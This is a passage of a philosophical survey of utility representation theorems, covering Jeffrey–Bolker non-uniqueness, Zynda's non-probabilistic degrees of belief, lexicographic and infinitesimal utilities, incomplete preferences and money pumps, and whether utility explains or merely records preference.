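The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided Savage's impossible acts by doing without acts of this kind. In his theory, which he set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), an agent ranks propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow", by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. If A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is an average weighted by their probabilities:

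u(A or B) = (p(A)u(A) + p(B)u(B)) / (p(A) + p(B)).

The mathematician Ethan Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated conditions under which suitable probabilities and utilities exist, and a theorem about how far they are unique. If p and u represent the agent's ranking, then so do p* and u* exactly when

u* = (au + b)/(cu + d) and p* = p × (cu + d)

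for some numbers a, b, c and d such that

- ad − bc is positive, which makes u* increase with u;
- cu + d is positive for every proposition to which the agent gives a positive probability; and
- cu + d equals 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The new probabilities p* and utilities u* still obey Jeffrey's averaging rule. For mutually exclusive propositions, p and p × u are both additive. So are p* = p × (cu + d) and p* × u* = p × (au + b), because they are linear combinations of p and p × u.

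For example, let a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1, and suppose a walker is thinking about tomorrow's weather.

| | p | u | p* | u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Sun or cloud | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 |
| Cloud | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sun or rain | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cloud or rain | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |
| Rain | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |

Both utility functions rank the six propositions in the same order. In the first description, the walker thinks sun and rain are equally likely, and the step from rain up to cloud is as large as the step from cloud up to sun. In the second, the walker thinks sun is three times as likely as rain, and the step from rain to cloud is three times as large as the step from cloud to sun. Even the ratios between steps can therefore vary, which makes the utilities of Jeffrey's agents less definite than those of Savage's.

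If c must be 0, utility is again unique up to positive affine transformations, because u* is then au + b divided by a constant, and the probabilities do not change. In the example, cu + 1 must be positive when u is 1 and when u is −1, so c must lie between −1 and 1. If utilities ran from −1,000 to 1,000, c would have to lie between −0.001 and 0.001. If utilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, c would have to be 0. Having no limit in either direction is a strong condition for an agent to meet, and it conflicts with Savage's postulates, which imply that utility is bounded.

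A single fact about the walker's beliefs would also be enough. If she thinks sun and rain equally likely, then 1/4 × (1 + c) = 1/4 × (1 − c), so c = 0. In *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), Richard Bradley treats the lack of uniqueness in Jeffrey's theory as a formal statement of the general problem that behaviour does not determine which beliefs and desires to attribute to people. His solution adds conditional attitudes, such as how much someone would want one thing if another were true.

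### Beliefs that are not probabilities

All the redescriptions so far attribute probabilities to the agent, though not always the same ones. The philosopher Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that the same preferences are also consistent with beliefs that break the laws of probability. He replaced each probability p with a degree of belief

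b = 9p + 1,

which runs from 1 for an impossible event to 10 for a certain one. These numbers do not add up as probabilities do. Heads and tails each get 5.5, which makes 11, but "heads or tails" gets 10.

An agent with these beliefs does not maximise expected utility. She multiplies the utility of each consequence by her degree of belief that she will get it, *subtracts the utility once*, and adds the results. Suppose a bet has utility 10 if a coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails. Its expected utility is 5 + 2 = 7. Under the new rule, its value is

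(5.5 × 10 − 10) + (5.5 × 4 − 4) = 45 + 18 = 63,

which is nine times as much. The same is true of every bet, because bu − u = 9pu. Both rules therefore lead to the same choices.

This undermines a common argument that rational people have probabilistic beliefs. The argument starts from the premise that rational preferences satisfy postulates like Savage's, and infers from the theorem that a rational person has probabilities and maximises expected utility. But the theorem implies only that we can *represent* the person that way, and we can also represent them using Zynda's rule.

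### Choosing between the descriptions

Expected utility is simpler than Zynda's rule, which adds a pointless subtraction. That is a good reason to prefer expected utility if, as the philosopher Patrick Maher thinks, probabilities and utilities are essentially devices for interpreting preferences. But on this view neither rule describes anything about the agent beyond her preferences, so simplicity cannot show that her beliefs are really probabilities.

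Baccelli rejects a similar argument from simplicity for state-independent utility. Economists may reasonably keep a simple assumption that is slightly false if their theory depends on it. But in the problematic cases, state-independent utility fits the agent's choices perfectly, so it is not that kind of approximation. Economics as a whole does not depend on it either, since economists who study insurance routinely let the utility of money vary with a person's health.

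Edward Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, thinks we need not choose between probabilities and Zynda's numbers, though probabilities may seem the more natural scale because they add up. He compares the two to different scales of length. On the metre scale, sticks of 1 and 2 metres laid end to end measure 1 + 2 = 3. If we replace each number with 10 raised to that power, the sticks measure 10 and 100, and together they measure 10 × 100 = 1,000. Lengths multiply on this scale, but the sticks have not changed. Elliott thinks Zynda's numbers differ from probabilities in the same harmless way.

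Elliott counts two descriptions of the same preferences as equivalent only if one fixed rule translates the beliefs and another translates the utilities, so that the same old number always becomes the same new number. Zynda's b meets this condition, since 1/2 always becomes 5.5. The two-state example does not, because the states have equal probabilities in one description and probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 in the other, and no fixed rule could turn 1/2 into both. The two agents therefore have different beliefs, although they make all the same bets.

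A third type of redescription splits one factor into two. If someone treats an event as having probability 1/2, we could say that their degree of belief in it is only 1/4 and that their attitude to risk raises the 1/4 to 1/2. According to Elliott, this is another real difference on the usual interpretation, because the new description attributes to the agent a psychological trait that the original does not.

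Zynda suggested, more cautiously, that the real features of someone's beliefs are at most those that all the possible descriptions share. Many philosophers have taken this to mean that only the order of likelihood is real. It would be a fact that someone thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that they think it *much* more likely.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that too much depends on the sizes of these differences. People can decide immediately whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. They take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because those probabilities are so close. If only the order of probabilities is meaningful, it also makes no sense to say that one person is more confident of something than another person is.

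Elliott rejects the cautious view for another reason. When lengths are joined, their values in metres add, while their values on a corresponding scale multiply. This difference does not show that adding metres is meaningless. What the numbers mean depends on the scale, so we cannot discover it by looking only at what all scales have in common.

### Evidence beyond preferences

Meacham and Weisberg think it is a mistake to infer beliefs from preferences. In their example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of Moriarty but leaves Holmes's preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem would wrongly assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow.

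Someone might doubt that such a person is possible, arguing that beliefs and desires are partly defined by the preferences they produce. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an extra claim about psychology, which does not follow from the theorem. They think the evidence is against any very tight connection, because beliefs are also tied to perception, memory, anger and fear. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk.

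The philosopher David Christensen tried to connect beliefs and preferences by a norm instead of a psychological law. He proposed that someone who is more confident of B than of A *ought* to prefer a prize if B is true to the same prize if A is true. If the person's preferences are also rational, their degrees of belief ought to be the probabilities in Savage's theorem. Meacham and Weisberg find a gap in this argument, because any numbers in the same order as the probabilities obey Christensen's norm equally well. They mention 1/(1 − p) − 2, where p is the probability, which is −1 for an impossible event, 0 for an even chance and 2 for a probability of 3/4.

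If evidence other than preferences can count, we can easily tell apart the two agents who make the same bets by asking whether they think the two states equally likely. The first would say yes and the second no. Their answers would also help us work out their utilities, since anyone who knows the probabilities can infer from the bets how much a pound is worth to each of them in each state. Economists have preferred bets because what people say may differ from the beliefs they act on. But the man whose wife is ill could accurately report how likely he thinks she is to survive, while his bets would mislead anyone who assumed that money meant the same to him whether she lived or died.

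## Vectors, infinitesimals and sets of functions in place of one number

The wine drinker who uses bread only to break ties has no utility function, but we can rank the drinker's bundles by two numbers, first the litres of wine and then the loaves of bread. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, proved that every preference ordering can be represented in this way, by giving each option a list of numbers. The better of two options has the larger number at the first place where their lists differ. The lists may have to be infinitely long.

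### Lists of numbers

We can build such a list from yes-or-no questions. For each option z, we ask whether x ≽ z, and we put these questions in some order. The list for x is its answers in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, and the questions concern coffee, tea and water in that order, then coffee gets 1 1 1, tea gets 0 1 1 and water gets 0 0 1.

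If x ≻ y, then by transitivity x gets a 1 wherever y does. The two lists differ somewhere, because on the question about x, x gets a 1 and y gets a 0. So at the first difference x has a 1 and y has a 0. When there are uncountably many options, an ordinary infinite sequence cannot hold all the questions, so the list has to continue through the ordinals ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and so on. Arranging an arbitrary set of questions in this way requires the axiom of choice.

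According to *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024), Chipman thought that utility is by nature a list, and that this idea is easier to understand than utility as a single number. He also objected that using a single number requires a countable set of options that separates all the others, a condition with no intuitive appeal in economics. The objection is fair, but nobody could consult a list with uncountably many entries.

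Short lists are more realistic. *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences* (Knoblauch 2003) describes a team of executives, each with a utility function. The top executive chooses between two proposals unless she is indifferent, in which case her second in command chooses, and so on down. The team may have no utility function even though every member has one, but a list with one number per executive always represents its preferences.

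### How long the list must be

In *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, Mandler (2020) measures how hard an ordering is to represent by counting the fewest yes-or-no questions needed to do so. Two questions are enough for four levels of preference. The first is whether an option is in the top two levels, and the second is whether it is in the better level of its pair. Ten questions are enough for 1,000 levels, and 20 for a million.

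If an ordering has infinitely many levels and can be represented by a utility function u, it needs one infinite sequence of questions, such as whether u(x) ≥ r for each rational r. A preference for more wine needs a sequence of the same length whether wine comes in any amount or only in whole litres.

The wine drinker needs two infinite sequences of questions, one after the other. The first contains, for every rational r, the question of whether the bundle has at least r litres of wine, and the second contains the same questions about bread. To compare two bundles with equal amounts of wine, someone working through the list would have to answer infinitely many questions about wine before reaching the first one about bread. An agent who prefers each later position in ω₁ to every earlier one needs a list at least as long as ω₁.

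If we alternate the drinker's questions about wine and bread in a single endless sequence, the resulting preferences do have a utility function. We can give the nth question the weight 3⁻ⁿ and define a bundle's utility as the total weight of its yes answers. When two bundles differ, the one with a yes on the first question where they differ has the higher utility, because the later weights add up to only half of that question's weight. Someone with these preferences is never indifferent between two different bundles.

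Mandler uses such preferences to show that the drinker lacks a utility function because every question about wine comes before any question about bread. This corrects textbooks that give as the reason that there are too many bundles to fit on a line, since the bundles do fit.

Using a list does not restore continuity either. Knoblauch proves that an ordering with a finite list has a continuous list if and only if, around every option, some stretch of the ordering has a utility function. The ranking defines which options are close. The wine drinker's ranking fails this test at two litres with no bread, because any stretch around that bundle includes all the bundles with slightly less than two litres, and so has no utility function.

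### Infinitely small weights

No real-number weights for wine and bread represent the wine drinker's preferences. Bread needs a weight that is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number, which is called an *infinitesimal*. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, uses the function

u(x, y) = x + εy,

where ε is a positive infinitesimal. The bundle (1.1, 0) then beats (1, 500), because 500ε is less than 0.1. For a third good that breaks the remaining ties, we can add ε²z.

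The compactness theorem of logic implies that infinitesimals exist. We start with all the true statements of ordinary arithmetic on the real numbers, and for each real number r we add the statement that a new number c is greater than r. Any finite collection of these statements is true of the real numbers if we let c be a large enough real number. By the theorem, they are then all true together in some number system. In that system 1/c is a positive infinitesimal, and the usual laws of arithmetic still hold.

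The representation is not unique. The infinitesimals 2ε, ε² and √ε would work as well as ε, and Rizza notes that there are uncountably many to choose from. No choice between bundles could give a reason to prefer one of them to another. Rizza's theorem covers orderings that, like the wine drinker's, split into a line of pieces that each have an ordinary utility function. For other orderings, Rizza cites a theorem by Skala, which uses a specially constructed number system.

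### Lotteries without continuity

Suppose someone can choose between a certain penny and a gamble that almost certainly pays a dollar but carries a tiny chance of death. The continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern requires that some chance of death be small enough to accept. A person who refuses the gamble however small that chance is can still have preferences over lotteries that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence.

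Melvin Hausner showed how to represent such preferences in 1954, and Nakamura credits him with the first lexicographic version of expected utility. The representation gives each outcome a list of utilities and each lottery a list of expected utilities.

| | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0 |
| Penny | 1 | 0 |
| Dollar | 1 | 1 |
| Dollar with probability p, otherwise death | p | p |

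The penny has a higher first utility than the gamble whenever p is below 1. The second utility matters only when comparing lotteries with the same chance of death.

Blume and colleagues state that, with n outcomes, a list of at most n − 1 utilities represents any preferences that are complete, transitive and independent. They sketch a geometric proof. With three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a plane, because two of the probabilities determine the third. An arrow runs from each lottery to every lottery that the agent prefers to it. If an arrow leads to a preferred lottery from one starting point, independence implies that it does so from any other, and that any sum of such arrows does too.

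The arrows therefore form a wedge that excludes the arrow of length zero, and we can draw a line through its corner with the whole wedge on one side or on the line. The distance an arrow moves away from the line is the gain in first utility. Arrows along the line, such as the one from the penny to the dollar, leave the first utility unchanged, so we need a second utility to rank them. Each step removes at least one dimension, so the process ends when there are finitely many outcomes, but it may not end when there are infinitely many.

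The first utility is unique apart from its zero and unit, but the second can be changed in more ways. Subtracting five times the first utility from the second gives new second utilities of 0 for death, −5 for the penny and −4 for the dollar. The preferences stay the same, because the second utility matters only when the first utilities are equal. The claim that a dollar has a higher second utility than death is therefore meaningless.

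Peter Fishburn explained the levels differently in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971), by sorting improvements into classes. Going from death to the penny is in a different class from going from the penny to the dollar, because no chance of the smaller improvement makes up for any risk of losing the larger one.

Infinitesimals can also represent this preference. Let death have utility 0, the penny 1 and the dollar 1 + ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. The gamble's expected utility is p(1 + ε), which is less than 1 for every real p below 1. But if probabilities can also be infinitesimal, and the chance of death is ε², the gamble is better than the penny.

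A list can also replace a single probability function. A player who is certain what the others in a game will do assigns probability 0 to anything else they might do, so expected utility gives no guidance on how to respond if they surprise her. Blume and colleagues describe players with a ranked list of beliefs, who turn to the next belief when the earlier ones don't settle what to do.

### Whether refusing every gamble is reasonable

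According to *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), practically every textbook on decision theory includes the objection that no chance of a small gain is worth any risk of a huge loss. A common reply is that people take such risks whenever they cross a busy street to look for a bargain. The paper argues that this behaviour does not settle whether people who refuse such risks are unreasonable.

Refusing is harder to defend when the gamble is repeated. Suppose each gamble pays 99 cents more than the penny and carries a one-in-a-trillion chance of death. Someone who accepts a million of them gains $990,000, with a total chance of death of about one in a million. A person with the utilities in the table has to refuse the whole package, however much money it offers. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* calls this objection challenging.

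Such a person would hardly ever decide anything on the basis of money, because almost every action, even bending down to pick up the penny, slightly changes the chance of death. Ignoring risks below one in a trillion does not solve the problem, because risks too small to count individually can add up to one that counts, as with Tversky's thresholds.

The philosopher Larry Temkin considered a series of annual incomes that starts above $1 million and falls by a dollar at a time to zero. He thought most people have the intuition that a large enough chance of gaining a dollar makes up for a small risk of losing one, but also that, for someone well off, no chance of gaining a dollar makes up for any risk of losing everything.

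These intuitions conflict if preferences are transitive and satisfy independence. Let the incomes, from highest to lowest, be o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on, and suppose that at every income the person accepts a 1% risk of losing a dollar for a 99% chance of gaining one.

1. A gamble with a 99% chance of o₁ and a 1% chance of o₃ is better than o₂.
2. Similarly, a 99% chance of o₂ and a 1% chance of o₄ is better than o₃. Putting this second gamble in place of o₃ improves the first one.
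3. Replacing the o₂ in the result with o₁ improves it again. So a 99.99% chance of o₁ and a 0.01% chance of o₄ is better than o₂.
4. Repeating these steps leads to a gamble between o₁ and an income of zero that is still better than o₂.

The argument guarantees only that the person will accept a risk of ruin of about 1 in 10²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a risk that small, so feeling that one would refuse it is poor evidence against continuity. Someone who accepts independence and still refuses the risk has to find a break in the series, meaning a dollar whose loss could not be offset by any chance of gaining another. Death may seem to be such a break, but a series of lives, each a second shorter than the last, would raise the same difficulty.

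The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* proposes keeping a single number but using it to represent only preferences strong enough to matter next to the most important ones in the situation. When death is among the possible outcomes, the penny and the dollar get the same utility, which means only that the person would not risk anything important to get the dollar instead of the penny. They get different utilities when only money is at stake. The drawback is that no single function covers both situations.

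### Incomplete preferences are not indifference

In Elster's example, someone wants to give an ice cream to whichever of two children will enjoy it more, but cannot compare their enjoyment. Suppose the shop offers a slightly larger scoop for the older child. The giver prefers the larger scoop to the ordinary one for the older child, but still cannot rank it against a scoop for the younger child.

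If the giver had been indifferent at the start, then by transitivity they would have preferred the larger scoop to the younger child's scoop, because the larger scoop is better than something exactly as good as the younger child's. They did not prefer it, so they were not indifferent. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*.

The argument is consistent with the giver having a ranking but being unable to identify it. Someone unsure which of two heavy suitcases weighs more will still be unsure after adding a sock to one, although one suitcase is heavier. But if the giver has no such hidden ranking, the preferences are incomplete. Neither a list nor a single utility function can then represent them, because any two lists, like any two numbers, are either equal or ranked.

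### Two functions for the ice cream

Suppose the giver takes seriously two views about how much the children enjoy ice cream, and finds one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on both views. The functions u₁ and u₂ give the value of each option on the two views.

| | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ + u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger scoop for the older child | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Scoop for the older child | 3 | 1 | 4 |
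| Scoop for the younger child | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Scoop split between them | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Coin toss for the scoop | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both functions rank the larger scoop above the ordinary one for the older child, but they differ on how either compares with a scoop for the younger child, as in the small-improvement case. Both also rank the coin toss above splitting the scoop, even though the giver cannot rank splitting it against giving it to either child.

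A *multi-utility representation* is a set of functions such that A ≽ B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high a value as B. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004) that preferences over lotteries have such a set of expected utilities if they satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness and the prizes form a compact set, such as all amounts of money from £0 to £100. The continuity axiom here requires that if two sequences of lotteries converge to A and B, and each lottery in the first sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then A ≽ B.

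The set is not unique. Adding 2u₁ + 3u₂ to the giver's set leaves the represented preferences unchanged, because this function ranks two options the same way as u₁ and u₂ whenever those two rank them alike. The preferences determine only the larger set we get by adding the functions together, multiplying them by positive numbers, adding constants and including limits.

Sets of functions can also represent preferences without lotteries. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, cite a theorem by Özgür Evren and Ok that every transitive relation can be represented this way, provided each option is at least as good as itself. We can prove it with the questions from Chipman's lists. For each option z, take the function that is 1 for options at least as good as z and 0 for all others. If x ≽ y, then x scores 1 wherever y does. If x is not at least as good as y,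 the function for y gives 1 to y and 0 to x.

Reading the same answers in order of priority would rank every pair, whereas requiring unanimity leaves some pairs unranked. But unanimity takes more questions. An ordering with 1,000 levels needs a separate question for each pair of neighbouring levels, or 999 in all, while ten are enough if the answers are read in order of priority.

A set of functions can represent even the wine drinker's preferences, but the set must be uncountable. If a countable set were enough, we could rescale its functions to lie between 0 and 1, give the nth one the weight 2⁻ⁿ, and add them up to get a utility function, which these preferences don't have.

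McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, use sets of functions whose values are lists to represent preferences over lotteries. The preferences must satisfy a strong form of independence, but they need not be complete or continuous.

### One function that works in one direction

Robert Aumann showed in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) that when preferences over lotteries are incomplete but satisfy independence and a continuity condition, some expected utility function respects every preference the agent has. If A ≻ B, the function gives A a higher number than B, and if A ~ B, it gives them the same number. For the giver, u₁ + u₂ is such a function. A giver who thought the two views equally likely would also rank the options by u₁ + u₂.

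But the numbers do not determine the preferences. Under u₁ + u₂, the ordinary scoops for the two children tie at 4, although the giver is not indifferent between them. The larger scoop gets 6, although the giver does not prefer it to a scoop for the younger child. Economists call a function that works only from preferences to numbers a *Richter–Peleg representation*, whether or not the options are lotteries.

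Such a function is useful for making choices, because an option with the highest number on a menu is never worse than another option on it. But an acceptable option may not get the highest number. If the giver has to choose between the two ordinary scoops and splitting, with no coin toss, splitting is not worse than either scoop. Yet no sum of u₁ and u₂ with positive weights ranks it highest. The two scoops average 2 on each view and splitting gets only 1.5, so at least one scoop always has a higher sum.

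Gorno and Monteiro (2021) prove in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* that this is a limit of expected utility rather than of one-way functions. If transitive preferences have any Richter–Peleg representation, then for each menu they have one whose highest-ranked options are exactly those that no other option on the menu beats, though different menus may need different functions.

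Gorno and Monteiro also give exact conditions for a one-way function to exist. For transitive preferences, their condition is equivalent to one from earlier work by Herden and others. There must be a countable collection of sets of options such that

- if a set contains an option, it contains every option at least as good; and
- whenever x ≻ y, some set contains x but not y.

Given such a collection, we can construct a one-way function by giving the nth set the weight 2⁻ⁿ and assigning each option x the total weight of the sets that contain it. Conversely, if u is a one-way function, the sets {x : u(x) > q}, one for each rational q, meet both conditions. For complete preferences, the requirement reduces to order separability.

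If preferences are not transitive, Gorno and Monteiro also require that no cycle x₁ ≽ x₂ ≽ … ≽ x₁ contain a strict preference. The condition on sets then applies to the preferences that follow from the agent's own by transitivity. When there are only countably many options, ruling out such cycles is enough. The ban on cycles still excludes someone who is indifferent between any two cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar, but prefers a cup with no sugar to one with 1,000 grains. A one-way function would have to give all the cups the same number.

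The conditions also show that a planner for infinitely many generations gains little by giving up completeness. A social welfare function that satisfied the Pareto principle and finite anonymity would be a one-way function for the incomplete ranking from which Svensson started. Basu and Mitra's theorem rules out such a function, so this ranking has no one-way function. The overtaking criterion has none either, since it satisfies both principles.

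### All the admissible functions together

*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) describes all the functions compatible with an agent's preferences at once, without using lotteries. It treats each preference A ≽ B as a favourable trade from B to A. Adding favourable trades and multiplying them by positive numbers produces a *cone* of favourable trades. A function is admissible if it gives no favourable trade a negative value.

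Suppose the giver's only preferences are for the larger scoop over the ordinary one for the older child, and for either child having a scoop over nobody having one. Then the admissible functions are those that satisfy

u(larger) ≥ u(older) ≥ u(nobody) and u(younger) ≥ u(nobody).

The sum of two admissible functions is admissible, and so is any positive multiple of one. The admissible functions therefore form a cone too, called the *dual cone*. If there are finitely many options, A ≽ B holds exactly when every function in this cone gives A at least as high a value as B. An observer who learns another of the giver's preferences adds an inequality and narrows the cone.

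An admissible function may give two options the same value even when one is strictly preferred. The function that gives every option 0 is admissible for everybody, and maximising it would not guide choice. Even complete preferences do not narrow the cone to a single function, because every strictly increasing transformation of an admissible function is also admissible.

### Does incompleteness lead to losses?

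The philosopher Johan Gustafsson extends the money pump to completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose the giver holds a voucher for the larger scoop for the older child. Someone offers to swap it for a scoop for the younger child, and then to swap that for an ordinary scoop for the older child. The giver does not prefer to keep what they have at either swap, so accepting both offers seems permissible. But the giver ends up with something strictly worse than the original voucher. In the table, the first swap lowers u₁ and raises u₂, the second does the reverse, and together they lower both by 1.

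This pump is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences, where the woman strictly preferred each new item and so had a reason to pay for it. The giver has no preference for either swap, so incompleteness allows the loss but does not require it.

The giver can avoid the loss in several ways. They could keep what they have unless every function ranks the new option higher, a rule Truman Bewley proposed for people with incomplete beliefs. They could fix a one-way function such as u₁ + u₂ and refuse any swap that lowers it. Or they could remember what they have given up and never accept anything worse than that. After swapping the larger scoop for the older child for a scoop for the younger child, they would refuse the ordinary scoop for the older child.

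Gustafsson answers the rule about memory with a principle he calls *decision-tree separability*: what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen. Two givers with the same preferences might both hold the voucher for the younger child, one having received it as a present and the other having swapped the larger scoop for it. The rule allows the first to accept the ordinary scoop for the older child but forbids the second from doing so, although they face the same choice. By Gustafsson's principle, their different pasts cannot justify treating them differently.

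But the complaint against the giver itself depends on the past. Neither swap is a mistake on its own, and the ordinary scoop is a bad result only because the giver once held a voucher for the larger one. If that history can make the sequence of choices irrational, it is hard to see why the giver may not consider it when making the second choice. The pump therefore gives people a reason to complete their preferences only if they already accept separability.

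The rule based on a one-way function does not depend on the past, so it satisfies separability. A giver who follows it chooses as someone with complete preferences would, and would turn down the first swap because 4 is less than 6. But the giver may not actually prefer the larger scoop for the older child to a scoop for the younger one. They may have given the two views equal weight only to keep their choices consistent, and unequal weights would have done that just as well.

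## Whether utility explains preference or only records it

A giver who refuses any swap that lowers u₁ + u₂ looks at a utility function first and chooses afterwards. The representation theorems work in the opposite order: an agent has preferences, and a theorist finds numbers to fit them. Some economists and philosophers infer that utility is a by-product of preference and cannot explain why anyone prefers one thing to another. Their argument makes three claims:

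1. Some rational preference orderings have no utility function, so choosing rationally cannot consist in maximising one.
2. An ordering that has one utility function has infinitely many, so there is no single quantity that the agent maximises.
3. Theorists define utility from preference, so an option's utility cannot be the reason why the agent prefers it.

### Choosing without a utility function

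The wine drinker who uses bread only to break ties has complete and transitive preferences. On Elster's thin theory these preferences are rational, yet no utility function represents them. A person can therefore be rational without maximising a utility function.

One could object that nobody chooses from uncountably many options, and that every preference ordering on a countable set has a utility function. The drinker without a utility function would then be a mathematical curiosity.

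The fact that a utility function fits someone's choices does not show that rational choice consists in maximising. Suppose a drinker chooses whichever bundle has more wine and looks at the bread only if the wine is equal. A utility function fits these choices in a shop that measures wine to the nearest thousandth of a litre, but none fits them in an imaginary cellar where any quantity of wine is available. Since the drinker reasons in the same way in both places, the existence of a function cannot be what makes the choices in the shop rational.

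The example shows that a person *can* choose rationally without maximising anything, but it doesn't rule out that some people do maximise, which the argument requires. An investor might score every fund by its expected return minus a penalty for risk, and buy the fund with the highest score. Her preference between two funds then comes from their scores.

### An arbitrary scale for a real quantity

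Two utility functions can represent the same preferences even if one assigns coffee a utility of 3 and the other assigns it 50, so neither number seems to be an amount of anything in the person's mind. Elster therefore calls utility "a mere shorthand for preferences". On this view, saying that someone maximises utility does not imply that they are trying to get as much as possible of some psychic "stuff".

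The same reasoning would imply that temperature isn't real, because water boils at 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. The numbers are a convention, but how hot the water is does not depend on them. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes how people could build a temperature scale by putting mercury in a narrow glass tube and numbering the heights it reaches.

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the kind most like temperature, because once we require its expectation to represent preferences, we can choose only its zero and unit. An ordinal utility function is like the mineral hardness scale, which runs from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond and records only which minerals scratch which. Hardness is real too. Diamond scratches quartz because of how its atoms are bonded, and the scale would record the same fact if its numbers ran from 1 to 1,000.

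So the existence of many equivalent utility functions does not show that they measure nothing. But people had more evidence for temperature than an ordering of hot and cold things. Mercury and alcohol thermometers roughly agree about which differences in temperature are equal, and in 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that does not depend on any particular substance. The additive and least concave utility scales for wine and bread, however, disagree about which steps are equal, and choices between bundles fit both scales. Anyone who thinks utility functions measure a real quantity needs evidence other than these choices.

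### The causal utility fallacy

A theorist assigns A a higher utility than B because a person prefers A. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa warned readers not to reverse this explanation by saying that the person prefers A because it has the higher utility. Hausman's Jill, who lists her options on lined paper, puts coffee on a high row because she likes it. If someone moved coffee to the bottom row, the list would be wrong, but Jill would still want coffee.

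The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the reversed explanation the "causal utility fallacy". His main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Adam and Eve each choose between two strategies, Dove and Hawk. The table gives Adam's payoff first and Eve's second.

| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays Dove | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Adam plays Hawk | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove. If Adam would choose Hawk, the theorist gives Hawk a larger payoff than Dove in that column. Binmore thinks it is nonsense to then say that Adam chooses Hawk *because* its payoff is larger, since the theorist made it larger because Adam would choose Hawk.

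Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, agrees that utility gives Adam no reason to choose anything, but denies that choices in a game can define its payoffs. If both players choose Hawk, an observer learns nothing about how they rank the outcomes that did not occur. Neither player can ever choose between both playing Dove and both playing Hawk, although the payoff table implies that both would prefer the first. The payoffs must therefore represent preferences the players already have. On this reading, "Adam chose Hawk because it had the higher utility" is a harmless way of saying that he chose what he preferred.

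### Measuring and defining

Luce and Raiffa's warning is about the numbers that theorists assign. It does not rule out a quantity in the agent's mind that produces the preferences and that the numbers measure. Similarly, a doctor infers a fever from the thermometer reading it caused.

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood distinguishes two interpretations of utility. *Formalists* hold that the only psychological facts are about how the agent ranks the options, and that a utility function redescribes this ranking. *Realists* hold that how strongly someone prefers one option to another is a further fact about their state of mind, and that the ranking is evidence of it. Wedgwood quotes Lara Buchak's description of the idea that a utility function corresponds to a "real mental state", which preferences help us to discover. For a realist, a representation theorem gives a reason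 to think that strength of preference is measurable, but does not define it.

The two interpretations have different implications for ordinary people. Savage's theorem requires an agent to rank infinitely many acts, including some that nobody has ever thought about. A formalist must say that someone who has ranked only a few dozen options has no unique utility function, because having one is nothing more than having a ranking that satisfies all the axioms. A realist can say that her preferences have definite strengths but her ranking is too sparse to reveal them, as a patient has a temperature even if nobody measures it.

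Realism therefore answers the objection that utility cannot explain preference because theorists define it from preference, but it does not show that the further quantity exists. The ranking alone cannot show this either, because the same preferences fit very different accounts of the mind behind them, as Zynda's example illustrates.

Defining "prefer" in terms of a quantity guarantees that the quantity explains preferences, but it can also make those preferences a poor guide to rational choice. Wedgwood considers a definition on which preferring A to B means expecting more money from A than from B. Such preferences are automatically transitive, and expected money explains all of them. However, people reasonably buy insurance although they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back, so it can be rational to choose against preferences in this sense. Utility would also be redundant,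 because expected money would already measure these preferences.

Wedgwood himself holds that a rational choice maximises the expected goodness of the outcome, where goodness does not depend on the agent's preferences. This fits how people usually explain their preferences. Someone who prefers coffee to tea may mention the taste, or the need to stay awake. A formalist can accept such explanations too, because they are about coffee and tea, not utility.

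### What a preference is

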